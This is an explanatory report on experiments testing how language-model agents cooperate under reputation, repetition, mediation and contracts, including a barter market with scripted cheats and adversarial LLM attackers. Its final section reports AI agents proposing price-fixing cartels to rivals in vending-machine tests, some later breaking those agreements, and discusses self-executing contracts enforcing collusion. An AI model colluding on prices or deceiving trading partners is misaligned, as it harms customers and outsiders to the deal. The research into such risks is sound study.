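| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
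| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Contracts outperformed mediation almost entirely because of the public-goods game. In that game, a mediator can safely contribute only if all three players delegate, because otherwise a player gains by staying out. If each player delegates 80% of the time, all three delegate in 51% of games, compared with 64% for a pair. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best choice and then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable".

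Contracts also needed everyone's consent, but agents signed the winning contract more reliably than they delegated to the winning mediator. Once everyone had signed, a well-designed contract made cooperation each agent's best choice regardless of what the others did. An agent under a contract has much less to work out than one that must infer a stranger's intentions from a list of past moves.

That probably explains much of the trouble with reputation. Outside the two Gemini versions, models defected in 50% to 100% of first rounds in the public-goods game and the traveller's dilemma, so bad records built up at once. Agents then punished partners that had defected in the previous round, defecting against them 80% to 100% of the time. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so agents had little reason to earn a good one. In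 further tests on the prisoner's dilemma, reputation worked better when another round was less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

Contracts raised the total payoff but did not always benefit every party. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned under full cooperation, which was possible only because others paid it. Claude averaged 0.56. In the public-goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, although its earnings varied widely between repeats.

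### When better-scoring models spread

*CoopEval* also simulated what might happen if users kept switching to the models that scored best. Over 1,000 steps, models with above-average payoffs became more common. The average score rose to 0.99 under repetition and to 1.00 under both mediation and contracts, but fell to 0.02 with no mechanism. (The researchers could not run this simulation for reputation.)

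The three mechanisms differed mainly in how well they worked with weak or erratic players. The agents did not learn during the simulation. Models such as GPT-4o became rare, and no new model entered that specialised in exploiting the rules.

Strategies tend to spread when the rules make them profitable. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies for social dilemmas with no enforcement, under either selfish or group-minded instructions. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whoever was earning more. In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over and the groups achieved 4% to 23% of the possible welfare, depending on the game, compared with 57% to 91% in groups of four.

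### A market with cheats in it

Ng and Shen built a market for three goods with 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent can make only one of the goods, at a cost of 1 per unit, and gains 3 from each unit of the other two goods it consumes. There is no money, so agents have to barter. An agent that makes two units and swaps them for one unit of each of the other goods gains 6 − 2 = 4. An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or take the goods and send nothing back.

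A fifth of all stock spoils each round, which discourages hoarding. Agents can trade only with seven to nine neighbours, but they can send messages and remember how each partner has behaved. They are prompted to care only about their own utility.

The market ran for 200 rounds under each of eight conditions. The researchers added scripted agents that always cheat: 4 after round 50, 4 more after round 100 and 8 more after round 150, which brought them to 47% of the market. Each score below is the sum of the honest agents' average utility in each of the rounds shown.

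| Condition | What it adds to talk | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | If both sides delegate a trade, the software swaps the goods at once | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Rewiring | Agents see trust scores, cut links to neighbours and request new ones | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Governance | A program detects cheating and inactivity, and imposes warnings, fines of 2 to 6 and suspensions | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
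| Talk only | Nothing | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Two agents sign delivery terms, and a party in breach pays the other 6 | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public scores | Everyone sees a trust score based on each agent's past trades | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints | A victim pays 1 to complain; a guilty agent pays 5, of which the victim gets 3; a false complaint costs a further 2 | 206 | 189 | 852 |
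| Sanctions | Any agent can anonymously spend 1 to take 3 from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Agents used the free mediator for 57.8% of their trades. Ng and Shen found no cheating in the remaining trades between honest agents. They suggest that the option of mediation discouraged cheating, since an agent that distrusted its partner could always insist on using the mediator.

Contracts reduced the number of completed trades to 2,717, compared with 12,563 with talk alone. Of 4,817 proposed contracts, agents rejected 723 and let 725 expire. A party breached 708 of the 3,330 that came due, or 21.3%. The fixed penalty may have been too small for large orders, because an agent that withholds three units can trade them elsewhere for goods worth 9. Ng and Shen do not say how large the contracts were or how many of the breaches the scripted cheats committed.

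Contracts did offer some protection. Before any cheats arrived, agents with contracts scored 271, well below the 318 of agents that could only talk. In the last 50 rounds they scored 287, slightly more than the talk-only agents' 283. The effort of proposing, reviewing and signing a contract for each trade held back the agents with contracts, and was unnecessary with honest partners.

The sanctions themselves probably lowered scores. Agents with sanctions scored only 189 in the first 50 rounds, when there were no scripted cheats to punish. Ng and Shen attribute the poor result to free-riding, which public-goods studies had already found, but agents that merely left punishment to others should have done about as well as agents that could only talk.

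The researchers then replaced the scripted cheats with language-model agents that tried to harm the mediated market. The strongest attack cut honest agents' utility by 13.3%, from 1,556 to 1,350, but those agents still gained from the market in every round. The researchers did not test such attacks on the other seven conditions, so nobody knows whether mediation withstands them better than, say, rewiring does.

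Each figure comes from one run. An early version of the attack raised honest agents' utility by 14%. Ng and Shen attribute this to the attackers acting as extra trading partners, but it might also have been chance. If chance can produce a difference of that size, the order of contracts, public scores and talk alone means little, since less than 10% separates them. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for mediation scoring more than twice as much as sanctions.

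### Why contracts won one comparison and lost the other

Drafting contracts was much easier in *CoopEval* than in the marketplace. Every agent proposed a contract, so the group needed only one good draft, and in most games everyone approved at least one proposal. In the marketplace, the researchers fixed the penalty, but each pair of agents had to agree on terms for every trade. The marketplace's mediator had the same advantage as contracts in *CoopEval*, because agents voted on its rules once and could then use it with a single action.

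The software also guaranteed different things. A *CoopEval* contract could include payments large enough to make cooperation the best choice for everyone. The marketplace paper describes its software as enforcing delivery, but the 708 breaches suggest that it only collected the penalty. A victim who received 6 points in compensation still lacked the goods, which could not happen in a mediated trade.

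Agents in the marketplace also lost much less by refusing to sign a contract. Without one, two *CoopEval* players would almost certainly defect on each other, but a marketplace agent could still trade, judge its neighbours by experience and go elsewhere if one cheated. In effect, every condition in the marketplace included repeated dealing, so contracts had to improve on trust that already worked fairly well.

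The results also depend on which models were tested. Mediation did worse than contracts in *CoopEval* partly because GPT-4o and Qwen used it badly, and the gap disappeared once selection had made such models rare. The marketplace study used only DeepSeek-V3, which had little trouble delegating. A different model might reverse the ranking, and the best current models are stronger than any in either study.

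When a firm's agent makes one large deal with a stranger, the situation is closer to the *CoopEval* setting. Hundreds of small trades with familiar partners are closer to the marketplace, and an agent making them would probably do better with a service it can switch on when a trade seems doubtful.

### Enforcement that is free and never fails

Both studies assume that software will carry out whatever the agents sign, without error and at no charge. The software detects every action, and no agent can refuse a payment or run out of points. One example contract in *CoopEval*'s prompts pays a player 18 points for cooperating in a game where the largest ordinary payoff may be only 3. To make such a payment, a real agent would need the money in its account or on deposit.

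Missed payments or fees could change the results. Under the contract that pays 2 for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, defecting becomes the better choice if the system collects fewer than half of the payments. Even if it collects every payment, a fee of more than 1 per player would leave two cooperators worse off than two defectors without a contract.

Mediation depends even more on the assumption. In the dataset deal, the mediator would need control of both the buyer's money and the supplier's file. It would also have to know that the file contained properly cleaned data, a check the marketplace does not require because all units of good A are the same. Repetition needs the least outside help, since agents only have to notice a breach and stop cooperating, so its score of 0.59 may carry over to real markets better than the others.

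### Agreements against outsiders

*CoopEval* warns that cooperation between agents can harm everyone else, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls such unwanted cooperation AI collusion. Suppose two suppliers compete for the dataset order, and each can do the cleaning for 4. Competition should push the price down to just above 4. If they agree to charge 9 and each wins half the orders, each makes an average of 2.5 per order across all orders. Either could charge slightly less, win every order and make almost 5 on each. This is another social dilemma, and a contract with a fine of more than 2.5 would solve it for the suppliers. The buyer would pay nearly 5 more for the same data and could not veto the contract, because it is not a party to it.

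Language-model agents already attempt such deals. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run simulated vending machines, reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to its rivals, according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026). Futurism reported that the price of bottled water rose to $3.

These cartels can be fragile without enforcement. In a later Andon Labs test (Vending Times, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and finished with the highest average balance, while Sol broke two and Kimi one. Customers benefited, at least where the broken agreements led to lower prices.

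High prices alone do not prove that anyone is enforcing a cartel, so Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested whether sellers punish a rival that cuts its price. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compared its rival's response with what happened in the original. Of the nine language models they prompted to set prices, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut. The others that kept prices high mostly followed crude rules that depended little on what happened in the market.

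Most of these models therefore lacked an automatic penalty for undercutting, which a self-executing contract would give a cartel. Courts generally refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, but a program that moves money when a price falls below 9 would enforce one just as well as it would an honest deal. A marketplace could refuse to run any contract between competing sellers that mentions prices, but the sellers might then disguise the penalty as a fee for something else.

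Using agents from several developers does not reliably reduce collusion either. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that sellers running on a mix of models were not always less prone to collude than sellers all running on the same one.

Authorities can also fine a cartel, but the effect on its price depends on how the fine is set. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) draws on a model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which a fixed fine has no effect on the price that a cartel eventually charges. Once the suppliers have accepted the risk of a fixed fine, the fine is the same whether they charge 6 or 9. Damages that rise with the overcharge lower the price, and they lower it further when detection is more likely.
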